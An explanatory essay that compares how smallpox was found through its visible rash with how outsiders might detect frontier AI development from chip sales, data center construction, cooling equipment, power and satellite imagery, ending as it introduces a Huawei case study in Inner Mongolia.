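# Observable signs of frontier AI development compared with the visible cases of smallpox

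## Smallpox's rash and the question it raises about AI

Smallpox was a disease caused by the variola virus, and it affected only humans. Meyer, Ehmann and Smith (2020), in *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, put the death rate at 30% for its severe form, variola major, and at about 1% for the milder variola minor. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and WHO's member states declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Health workers could find cases partly because nearly everyone who spread the disease had a rash that a neighbour could recognise. Some researchers and policymakers would like to find dangerous work on artificial intelligence (AI) by similarly recognisable signs, and stop it if necessary. It is disputed whether such work produces any sign as dependable as the rash.

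### One case, from exposure to containment

*Somalia and Djibouti*, a chapter by Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson and colleagues in WHO's history *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (1988), describes the last natural case of smallpox. The patient was Ali Maow Maalin, a 23-year-old hospital cook in Merca, a Somali port of 30,000 people. On the night of 12 October 1977, a vehicle carrying two smallpox patients stopped at the hospital for directions, and Maalin rode with them to the smallpox office about 100 metres away. He spent only a few minutes near the patients. He had once worked as a temporary vaccinator but had never been successfully vaccinated himself.

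Maalin felt nothing for ten days. Smallpox's incubation period lasts 7 to 19 days, during which the infected person has no symptoms and is not contagious, according to the US CDC's guide *Clinical Signs and Symptoms of Smallpox*. His fever began on 22 October, and the hospital admitted him on the 25th with suspected malaria. The rash appeared on the 26th, but staff mistook it for chickenpox and sent him home the next day. By the 29th he suspected smallpox but told no one in authority because he feared the isolation camp. A nurse reported him on the 30th.

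The smallpox staff confirmed the diagnosis and isolated him. They closed the hospital to new admissions and vaccinated everyone in it. They traced 91 people who had met him face to face, 12 of them with no vaccination scar, and checked their temperatures daily for 18 days. Teams vaccinated the 50 houses around his home and then the 792 houses of his ward, while checkpoints caught people entering or leaving the town. They vaccinated 54,777 people in two weeks, and nobody else developed smallpox.

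### Why the timing of the rash mattered

In this method, which epidemiologists call surveillance and containment, health workers find each case, isolate it and vaccinate the people around it. The campaign had originally planned to vaccinate at least 80% of every country's population. Breman (2021) recounts in *Smallpox* that vaccinators in India and in West and Central Africa gave more doses than the census counted people, but smallpox kept spreading because much of the vaccine was bad. Under the newer method, searchers went from village to village asking about rashes. A paid guard kept the patient at home until the crusts fell off, and vaccinators vaccinated people in the neighbouring houses and in villages within 5 kilometres. They also telegraphed or phoned the health authorities in the places where the patient had probably caught the disease and in those he had since visited.

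All of that depends on reaching a patient before he has infected many others. Smallpox made this easier because the virus left the body mainly from sores in the mouth and throat, which broke open at about the time the skin rash appeared. In *Epidemiology*, another chapter of the WHO history, Fenner and colleagues report that infectiousness peaked in the first week of rash and that people very rarely passed the disease on before the first day of rash.

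Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, expressed this point mathematically. Let R₀ be the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, and let θ be the share of those infections that occur before symptoms appear or come from people who never develop any. If health workers isolate every case the moment symptoms appear, each case still infects R₀ × θ others on average, so isolation alone ends the outbreak only if θ is below 1/R₀. For smallpox, with the rash as the symptom, they took R₀ to be between 4 and 10 and θ between 0 and 20%. At R₀ = 5 and θ = 10%, each case infects an average of 0.5 others and the outbreak dies out. At the top of both ranges, each case infects two others, and vaccination is needed as well. Pandemic influenza, with θ at 30 to 50%, is much harder to stop by isolation.

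Missed cases can also let an outbreak grow. If isolation reaches only three-quarters of patients in the R₀ = 5 example, the average number of people each patient infects rises from 0.5 to about 1.6. Vaccination gave the smallpox teams some margin for error because it worked even after exposure. Larry Brilliant, a physician who took part in the campaign, says in Quanta Magazine's *How to Permanently End Diseases* that it could stop the disease up to six days after infection.

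### Four tests for a sign

Here, a sign is anything an outsider can observe that indicates an infection or an AI project. The history of smallpox suggests four questions to ask about any sign.

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that show the sign. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* says that eradication requires diagnostic tools sensitive and specific enough to detect infection that can lead to transmission. Silent infections, which have no recognisable symptoms, are a problem for control only if they spread the disease. Smallpox had some silent infections, but they seem to have spread it little. Polio is much harder to detect from symptoms. About 95% of the people it infects have no symptoms or only generic ones such as fever, according to Quanta Magazine, so health officials have to look for the virus in environmental samples instead.

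A sign's specificity is the share of non-cases that do not show it. Smallpox was most often confused with chickenpox. Khan, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, report that only 265 of 879 specimens from Somalia in 1977 contained the virus. Staff used the laboratory largely to settle doubtful diagnoses, so this figure makes the rash look more misleading than it was. A false alarm about smallpox meant an unnecessary journey and specimen, but false alarms about AI could have far worse consequences. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses a proposal for rival states to watch each other's AI programmes and sabotage any that came too close to dominance. It warns that a state could miss a real advance or attack over normal activity. False alarms are a bigger problem when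 dangerous projects are rare. If one large computing project in a thousand is dangerous, a sign that every dangerous project shows, and that 99% of harmless ones do not, will still point to about ten harmless projects for each dangerous one.

The sign must also appear early enough to act on. Maalin had his rash for four days before anyone reported him, and the teams could still recover from the delay. AI may leave less time to respond. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that each more capable model speeds up work on its successor, so the higher a pause agreement sets its limit, the less time a violator needs to get from there to dangerous AI.

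Finally, smallpox scarred its survivors, mostly on the face, so investigators could find evidence of past cases years later without relying on anyone's reports. Breman reports that India's national surveys of 1977 found no pockmarks among 271,897 preschool children and 650 cases among some 1.45 million adults, all from infections before 1975, as one would expect if transmission had stopped. Such checks mattered because WHO's standard of proof was two years without a case, under surveillance that would have detected one, as CDC's *Smallpox Surveillance* (1978) explains. An AI project leaves no comparable visible mark. It may leave invoices and computer logs, if someone keeps them, and it leaves a model that fits on a disk or two.

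### What an AI project is made of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train it by passing data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output is good enough. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

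Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, specialised processors that they install by the thousand in data centers, buildings with the power and cooling to run them. Since chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, also from Epoch AI, put the world total at more than 15 million H100e, drawing over 10 gigawatts before the overheads of servers and buildings. The total has since grown, and in November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year.

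An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run project might get 40% of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, drawing about 7 megawatts before overheads. A thousand would take nine or ten months and draw a tenth of the power. Training compute therefore does not determine a project's footprint (the chips, buildings, power, heat, money and staff it needs), because a developer willing to train for longer can manage with a smaller one.

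Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If it rises fourfold, 2,500 chips can do in a month what previously took 10,000. Better methods therefore weaken compute thresholds, which are amounts of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A threshold written into law stays fixed while the capability developers can reach with that amount of compute rises.

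### How far the comparison holds

In the comparison, an infection corresponds to a dangerous AI project and the rash to the project's footprint. A silent carrier corresponds to a dangerous project with a small footprint. Distributed training, which means training one model on hardware spread over several sites, makes each site less conspicuous without necessarily reducing the total footprint. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, notes in his newsletter Import AI that a lot of AI policy assumes governments can monitor large data centers. He was discussing a Google DeepMind method that cut the bandwidth needed between sites by a factor of 100.

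The comparison is weakest on intent, because a company or state can choose to hide much of its AI development, while no smallpox patient could choose to be infectious without a rash. People did sometimes hide the disease. Maalin kept quiet for a day, and Somali programme staff suppressed reports of smallpox until March 1977. But an AI developer can also reduce the signs themselves by buying chips through intermediaries, splitting them between buildings or accepting a slower run. Any of these might serve a covert project, meaning AI development that its owner hides from those entitled or trying to know of it. Rivals can misjudge each other even without such efforts. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap but capable models, and over the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, as evidence that a competitor's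 progress is hard to gauge.

A laboratory could settle whether a patient had smallpox, but "dangerous AI development" has no agreed definition, let alone a test. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book arguing for a halt to superintelligence. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could check for that in a half-trained model, so the draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt at superintelligence. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who presents a similar treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, concedes that telling benign from dangerous AI activity is a challenge for verification.

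Most proposals therefore use training compute as a stand-in for danger. This is reasonable because compute is measurable and the most capable models have needed a great deal of it. But it is a different kind of evidence from a rash, because the virus caused the rash, while compute is an input that many harmless projects also use.

People disagree about how far monitors can rely on the physical footprint of frontier AI development. Some think nobody can hide this work, because it needs data centers and power sources, which War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls "visible physical infrastructure". Others expect algorithms to improve until a dangerous project needs too little hardware for outsiders to notice. A third group would rather track the chips and the people who use them than buildings and power, which look much the same whatever the chips are doing.

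## How visible smallpox was in practice

Laboratory work from the last decade or so of smallpox found that some healthy people carried the virus. They seem to have hardly ever passed it on, though most of the evidence for this is indirect. Popular accounts of eradication often treat the rash as a perfect sign. Quanta Magazine says that nobody could have smallpox, be contagious and still look healthy, and Breman's table of the disease's features lists "None" under asymptomatic carriers.

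### Virus in healthy people

In the early 1970s, J. K. Sarkar and colleagues swabbed the throats of people who lived with smallpox patients, four to eight days after the patient's rash appeared. About 10% of 328 household contacts had live virus in their throats, and only about 12% of those carriers developed smallpox (reviewed in Milton 2012, *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?*). Earlier vaccination cannot fully explain why so few carriers fell ill, because among 59 unvaccinated contacts, 16 (27%) carried the virus and one fell ill.

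These figures are harder to interpret because all the contacts were vaccinated when they were examined. Milton thinks this made little difference, since doctors usually consider vaccination too late to prevent the disease from four days after exposure. But Brilliant, the campaign physician, put the limit at six days. If he was right, some of the 15 who stayed well may have done so only because of the vaccine, and they would not be examples of naturally silent infection.

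Blood tests, like the swabs, suggest that some people caught smallpox without becoming visibly ill. Capobianchi, Di Caro and colleagues (2022), in *Monkeypox 2022 outbreak in non-endemic countries*, cite a village survey in which 27.3% of people had antibodies to the virus, but only 14% had been visibly ill. They place the village in Africa, but according to *Clinical features*, a chapter of the WHO history, G. G. Heiner and colleagues did the survey in West Pakistan in 1968–1969.

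Vaccination also produces antibodies, so Heiner's team needed a comparison group. They tested 143 vaccinated people who had stayed healthy after sharing a house or compound with a recent patient, and 62 people from the same villages who had not been so close to a case. Nobody in either group had been vaccinated in the previous nine months. The team looked for a kind of antibody that fades fairly soon after vaccination or illness, and found high levels in 54.5% of the close contacts and 6.5% of the others. About half of the healthy contacts had therefore probably been infected recently. *Clinical features* points out that some may have had a fever or a few spots that the family ignored, so not all of these infections were strictly silent. Still, counting every infection, the rash in Heiner's village had a sensitivity of only about a half.

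### Why silent infections did not keep the disease going

Sarkar and colleagues found about as much virus in the throats of healthy carriers as in those of mild smallpox patients, and they warned against assuming that carriers were harmless. But according to Milton, nobody found evidence that a healthy household contact had infected anyone.

Milton's explanation is that patients spread smallpox mainly through very fine particles from deep in the lungs, and that carriers had the virus only in their throats. Experiments on monkeys lend this some support. When researchers put the virus on the lining of the lips, palate or nose, only 10% of the animals developed a general rash, but all of them did when the researchers scratched it into the windpipe. The idea remains a conjecture because no one published a systematic study of virus in the lungs of patients who survived, and leading authorities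 disagree about how much fine particles mattered.

Contact tracing provides more direct evidence. In *Smallpox and its eradication*, Fenner and colleagues report that the campaign's epidemiologists believed the vast majority of cases came from close contact with someone who had an obvious rash. Milton cites the epidemiologist Thomas Mack, who found a clear exposure to a known patient in 85% of cases. Milton interprets the other 15% as infections from virus that drifted through the air, but some may have come from silent carriers or from ordinary patients whom nobody had reported.

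But tracing could not rule out silent spread inside a household, because healthy carriers mostly lived with patients. If a carrier infected his sister, investigators would have blamed the patient in the next bed. Tracing was much better at ruling out silent spread between villages, because a carrier who took the disease somewhere new would have started an outbreak with no visible source. Spread between villages also mattered more to the campaign, because its teams vaccinated the whole household as soon as they found one patient in it.

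The best evidence that silent carriers did not keep smallpox in circulation is that the campaign succeeded by acting only on visible cases. If carriers had done so, new rashes would have kept appearing after the last known patient recovered, and none did. Fenner and colleagues add that eradication would have been much harder in countries as populous as India and Bangladesh if hidden infections had mattered. They still think that healthy contacts, or people in the incubation period, probably infected someone occasionally. That is compatible with the range Fraser and colleagues used, in which up to 20% of transmission occurred without symptoms.

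### Patients whom doctors failed to recognise

A bigger practical problem was the patient who did have smallpox, and could spread it, but did not look the part.

Vaccination often produced such patients, because it could weaken the disease without preventing it. A. R. Rao, who studied thousands of cases in a Madras hospital, classed 25% of his vaccinated patients as having "modified" smallpox, compared with 2% of the unvaccinated. *Clinical features* describes this type as having few spots, which usually crusted over within ten days. Nobody died of it. Other vaccinated people had a fever of about 39 °C that passed within two days, but no rash. J. H. S. Gear, a doctor who got vaccinated each time he met a case, recalled examining a South African patient who coughed in his face. Twelve days later, Gear had chills, a high fever and a sore throat, but only two blisters that resembled smallpox,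 one on an ankle and one on a wrist.

Sometimes the only symptom was a sore eye. *Conjunctivitis and subclinical infection in smallpox*, by C. H. Kempe and colleagues, describes this form in the families of patients. Of 55 close contacts, 21 developed conjunctivitis and no other illness, and the team recovered smallpox virus from the eyes of 12. Capobianchi and colleagues say that nobody has documented transmission from people who had smallpox without a rash.

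Mild smallpox with a rash could spread without being recognised. In Yugoslavia in 1972, two patients with mild illness went about undiagnosed, and one infected 11 people and the other 16. Mild cases shed less virus than severe ones, but they met far more people because they felt well enough to go out, while severe cases were usually in bed before they became infectious.

It is hard to say how much less infectious vaccinated patients were. Fenner and colleagues report that in villages in Pakistan, vaccinated patients were only a quarter as likely as unvaccinated patients to infect the people they lived with. Of their contacts, 3 of 52 fell ill, compared with 83 of 390 for unvaccinated patients. But vaccinated patients tended to live with vaccinated people, who made up 48 of those 52 contacts and 271 of the 390. Among unvaccinated contacts alone, vaccinated patients infected 2 of 4 and unvaccinated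 patients infected 68 of 119. Four people are far too few to support a firm conclusion, but the data give little reason to think that a mild case was safe to live with. Distance from the patient may have mattered more. In rural Pakistan, Mack and colleagues found that nearly every susceptible person in a patient's own compound caught the disease however ill the patient was, while severe cases spread it much more to other compounds.

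Variola minor raised the same difficulty across whole countries. Many patients were up and about during their most infectious days, and Fenner and colleagues think this partly explains why variola minor persisted in Brazil, Britain and the United States after variola major had gone. *Clinical features* shows a Somali woman on the twelfth day of her rash who had only a few marks on her face and had been up and about throughout. Somalia's last epidemic was variola minor, and the teams there ended it even though the less visible cases made the search harder.

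At the other extreme, some patients were too ill to show the usual rash. In haemorrhagic smallpox, which made up about 3% of the 6,942 cases in one of Rao's series, patients bled into the skin and often from the eyes, gums or elsewhere. It could kill within days, and one woman in *Clinical features* died on the fourth day of her illness, about when an ordinary rash would have been starting. Where smallpox was no longer common, doctors repeatedly missed imported haemorrhagic cases, and outbreaks followed.

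A missed case of haemorrhagic smallpox did not stay hidden for long. *Smallpox and its eradication* reports that Rao traced the contacts of 385 haemorrhagic patients and found that many caught smallpox, but none in the haemorrhagic form. Most people infected by a missed patient would therefore have developed a recognisable rash about two weeks later, and health workers could begin their search from those cases. People looking for covert AI projects could not count on later cases to reveal what they had missed, because one hidden project need not lead to a visible one.

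Doctors also missed ordinary smallpox, especially where they no longer expected it. Some mistook it for chickenpox, although Breman explains that smallpox spots were densest on the face and limbs and were all at the same stage, while chickenpox spots cluster on the trunk. In January 1970 an electrician who had just returned from Karachi entered a hospital in Meschede, West Germany, with a fever that looked like typhoid. He developed a rash three days later, and doctors with access to an electron microscope took two more days to confirm a disease that many Indian villagers would have known by sight. By then he had infected 17 people on three floors, although he had been in isolation from the start. One was a visitor who had spent 15 minutes in the building and had never gone near the ward. Airborne spread on this scale was very rare, and dry air, the patient's cough and the hospital's draughts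 all contributed.

Smallpox could be controlled even if a modest number of cases were missed. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* (Porco, Holbrook and colleagues, 2004) simulated the arrival of ten infected people in a population of 10,000. It assumed that up to 5% of vaccinated patients would have an illness too mild to diagnose without a special search. Vaccinating and monitoring the people around each known case still ended most simulated outbreaks quickly, provided that health workers traced 95% of household contacts and 80% of work and social contacts. These results come from a model, and many real programmes could not have traced contacts that thoroughly.

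### Visible cases that nobody reported

Far more cases were missed because no report reached the authorities, even though people had seen the rash. Fenner's *Smallpox and its eradication* gives some 132,000 reported cases worldwide in 1967. According to Breman, surveys of facial scars in Bangladesh later showed that officials had heard of fewer than 5% of cases before the eradication programme began there. If reporting had been equally poor everywhere, the true total for 1967 would have been above 2.6 million.

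Fenner and colleagues note that people with an obvious smallpox rash often travelled long distances across India by bus and train. Other passengers could see the rash, but the public health service, which needed to know about it, could not. Tatanagar railway station was the source of dozens of cases in surrounding states and districts before the programme stepped up its work there.

A whole country could appear free of smallpox, as Somalia did in February 1976, when the only known cases in the world were in neighbouring Ethiopia. Henderson, who ran the campaign from WHO's headquarters, agreed that Somalia and Sudan each needed an epidemiologist. In a memorandum reproduced in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, he wrote that he feared "unknown foci" of the disease. He also wrote that WHO had no money to fund even the Ethiopian programme beyond April or May.

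Seven months later, a laboratory confirmed smallpox in two patients in Mogadishu. Somalia had apparently had no cases for 14 years. Khan and colleagues report that investigators searched the border with Ethiopia but never found the source of the infection. Somalia recorded 39 cases in 1976, but the country's own programme staff were suppressing reports during those months. The number of field workers then rose from 381 in March 1977 to 3,301 in June, and the surviving case list for the whole epidemic has 3,255 names.

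Some of that increase was real spread and some was better counting, and nobody can now separate the two. Khan and colleagues say that the records do not allow an estimate of what share of cases the searchers found. The rash was as easy to recognise in 1976 as in 1977, but by 1977 more people were looking for it and officials were more willing to pass on what they heard.

### How the campaign organised the search

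The campaign sent out searchers instead of waiting for reports. According to Lane, a patient's contacts were usually easy to find because infection normally required prolonged face-to-face contact. The searches were largest in the Indian subcontinent, where 150,000 field workers took part at one point. Breman says the searches found many more cases and infected villages than routine reporting had.

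Searchers could not be everywhere, so the campaign also paid the public to report cases. In February 1977, Somalia introduced a cash reward of 200 Somali shillings for the first person to report an outbreak, and the same amount for the health worker who checked the report. The reward covered only the first case in each outbreak, and only if the rash was less than six weeks old and a laboratory confirmed smallpox. People therefore gained nothing from false reports and had a reason to report early, while health workers had a reason to follow up rumours they might otherwise have dismissed. Khan and colleagues report that the scheme improved detection overall but did less among nomads, who were the hardest people to reach by any method.

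Staff logged reports of suspected cases in rumour registers for investigation, and used laboratory tests to check diagnoses. From August 1977, Somali teams had to collect specimens from people they had diagnosed with smallpox and from people with suspected chickenpox, especially the unvaccinated. The tests exposed false alarms and could also reveal smallpox that had been misdiagnosed as chickenpox, as had happened to earlier patients and would happen to Maalin that October.

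All of this work to turn sightings of the rash into reports cost money, and the campaign was short of it for most of the time it ran. International assistance came to about $98 million between 1967 and 1979, roughly twice what WHO's Director-General had forecast in 1966 for a ten-year programme.

### Proving that no cases remained

Once searches stopped finding patients, WHO had to show that none remained. This was harder than finding an outbreak, because a poor search could find no patients even where smallpox persisted. WHO adopted its two-year rule for this reason. Between 1977 and 1980, international commissions visited 79 countries with 3 billion people in total. Another 121 countries, where the risk was lower, submitted written statements. Laboratories received about 17,000 specimens in the process.

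In India, the International Commission checked the national pockmark surveys by carrying out smaller ones of its own. According to Breman's figures, the national teams found facial pockmarks on about 0.04% of adults, while the commission found them on 94 of 14,307 adults, or 0.66%, about 15 times the national teams' rate. The commission may have gone to places where smallpox had been common, or its examiners may have looked more carefully. The difference mattered little for certification, since adults could have caught the disease decades earlier. Neither the national teams nor the commission found pockmarks on preschool children, whose scars would have had to be recent.

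Scars were a less reliable record of smallpox in countries that had variola minor. Khan and colleagues note that it left pockmarks less often than variola major did, so a survey that found no scars would have been weaker evidence that smallpox was absent in Somalia than in India.

Virus stored in laboratory freezers was one source of infection that neither a rash nor a scar could reveal. In 1978, after the last natural case, smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England. According to Breman, the virus travelled through ducting from a laboratory to a photographer's office on the floor above. WHO could deal with this danger only by finding out which laboratories held the virus and persuading them to give it up. By May 1980 the number of laboratories holding it had fallen from 76 to 6.

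### Polio, where most infections are silent

Polio eradication can't rely on symptoms alone to find infected people, because the great majority have no distinctive symptoms but can still pass the virus on. Doctors look for sudden paralysis in children, which is distinctive but follows only a small fraction of infections.

Such a warning can come late. Even if one infection in twenty produced a recognisable illness, which is a generous assumption, the chance that the first 13 people infected in a town would all go unnoticed is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. With smallpox in an unvaccinated town, the first or second patient would normally have had a rash that the neighbours recognised.

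Testing sewage and other environmental samples picks up infections that nobody has noticed, but a positive sample identifies only a place. Nobody can isolate the carrier or list the people he has met, which was the core of the method used against smallpox. Instead, according to Quanta Magazine, health workers run further vaccination campaigns across the area and repeat the tests until the virus no longer turns up.

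Polio has taken longer to eradicate than smallpox, partly because of silent infection and partly because of its vaccines. Neither of its two vaccines works as well as the smallpox vaccine, and the live one can mutate and cause polio itself. The intensified campaign against smallpox took about a dozen years. The polio campaign began in 1988 and hoped to finish by 2000. It had eradicated two of the virus's three strains by 2019, and it missed its later target of 2023 for the third.

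## The view that frontier AI development cannot be hidden

If frontier AI is easier to find than polio, it is because of the hardware it needs. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a building full of them needs heavy machinery to remove it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a public database of large sites, argues that cooling makes big data centers discoverable. An owner can't easily hide the huge chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating.

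That claim covers only large data centers, so it doesn't rule out developing dangerous AI in secret. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article about splitting training between sites, goes further and argues that so few companies own large numbers of chips that a government could easily track their purchases. Cloud companies already record how heavily customers use their hardware, so they know who is renting a lot of it. Anyone who tried to build large data centers in secret would struggle to get enough chips and suitable land, and each building would still be too big to conceal.

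### What outsiders can see, and when

Chip sales provide the first evidence. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI estimates sales of chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei using financial reports and analysts' figures. Investors and researchers can therefore tell roughly how many chips exist, but not where they are. Sales give only a few months' warning, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after it is sold.

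News of an order can come much earlier. In September 2026 the news site TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center under construction in Inner Mongolia. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, the site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, so outsiders heard of the plan at least a year ahead. The information came from people familiar with the project and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. DeepSeek meant to use the chips for inference and had no plans to train models on them.

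Local officials usually learn of a data center before construction starts. Its backup diesel generators pollute the air, so in the United States the owner normally needs an air permit. The application gives the number and size of the generators and often the address, the owner and the blueprints. Many local governments put these documents online.

Once construction begins, anyone can follow it in satellite images. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that show cleared land and new roofs, though they are too coarse to show a generator. The hiring is also hard to miss. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a site like OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, Texas, takes a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build. Among the first sites Epoch AI tracked, the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt (GW) of power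 ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was a projection by Elon Musk's company xAI for Colossus 2, its second data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, gave much less warning because the company moved into an existing building. The US congressman Pallone (2026) writes in a letter to Musk that xAI began converting a former factory in June 2024 and had at least 16 gas turbines there by the 12th. Epoch AI credits the site with 100,000 H100e by 2 September, less than three months later.

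A new grid connection is normally another early sign, because the electricity company has to know about it and often has to build a substation. At Colossus 1, however, the new substation came after the site had opened. The site opened in July with a connection of only 8 megawatts (MW), as Data Center Dynamics reports. The turbines powered the first chips until the substation could supply 150 MW, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*. A developer who can't wait for a grid connection, or would rather not request one, therefore has to put a small power station next to the building.

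Monitors can best judge how much computing a data center can hold from its cooling equipment, but builders install that equipment near the end of construction, after the roof and walls.

Company accounts show spending throughout development. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, put the capital spending of the 14 largest publicly owned data center operators at close to $750 billion for 2026. Investors can see such totals, but may not be able to identify the spending on a single project.

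### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI's researchers learn of most data center sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases, and then search for them in images. They seldom discover a site from images alone. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings from their similarity to an Amazon data center in Indiana. Sometimes they find one site while studying another. When they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

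Epoch AI's researchers tell a data center from a warehouse or factory by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power. The team can estimate a site's computing capacity and cost from its power.

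The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. They have compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. On one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that together the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 MW at the industry's conversion rate of 4,396 watts for every three gallons a minute.

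The next step is to work out how much of the site's power goes to the computers. IT power is what the servers and network equipment use. Facility power also includes the cooling itself, lighting and losses in the power supplies. The cooling plant has to remove the heat from the IT equipment and from some of the rest, so its capacity lies between the two figures. Epoch AI therefore calculates:

IT power = heat removed per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

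Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. The researchers normally set it at 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and at 1.4 for all others. At 1.2, the Omaha building would have about 175 to 210 MW of IT power. If the facility power is already known, for example because a utility has published it, dividing it by about 1.3 gives a rough figure for IT power.

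Estimating the number of chips from the power involves more guesswork, because satellite images don't show the inside of the building. If the owner has not disclosed the type of chip, the researchers infer it from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, they assume that a Microsoft data center running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment.

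A site's power demand can also be estimated from its number of chips. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of the other equipment. Globaïa, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists an xAI cluster in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s at 17.3 MW, or about 1.45 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 145 MW of IT power and, with the factor of 1.3, about 190 MW of facility capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity, so the site would draw roughly 115 to 150 MW on average, about as much as 115,000 to 150,000 American homes. Colossus 1 had a reported capacity of 150 MW.

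At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the site would cost about $5.5 billion. That is a large sum for most organisations, but less than 1% of what Arnold expected the 14 largest operators to spend in 2026.

### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI judges that an estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the two cases where it obtained a site's actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI had already tuned the model using those reference figures, which accounts for some of the agreement.

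Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. The model at first gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers.

Even rough measurements can expose a false official account. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company and official statements about two sites with images of them. The author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent check on the database's methods, but the comparisons are easy to follow.

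One of the sites is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the data center company Khazna announced a 100 MW facility there, due to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Satellite images had shown fenced construction yards on the land in May, five months before the announcement. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April it had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

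Khazna had exaggerated its progress, while in Memphis local officials understated xAI's activity. They said the company was running only 15 gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs showed 35 on the site. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025), thermal images showed that nearly all of them were running. After public complaints, xAI began to remove turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

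The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines. But somebody had to count them, and in Memphis the people with a reason to do so were campaigners worried about air pollution. Much the same happened at Colossus 2. According to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, xAI brought 27 turbines on truck trailers to Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, and ran them without the required permits. With nearly 500 MW of turbines, the site was in effect a power station. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* includes drone footage of their heat. Satellites may eventually make such flights unnecessary, since the company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

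### Horinger, a test in China

American sites are the easiest to study because so many of the records are public. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to a harder case in China, a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips.

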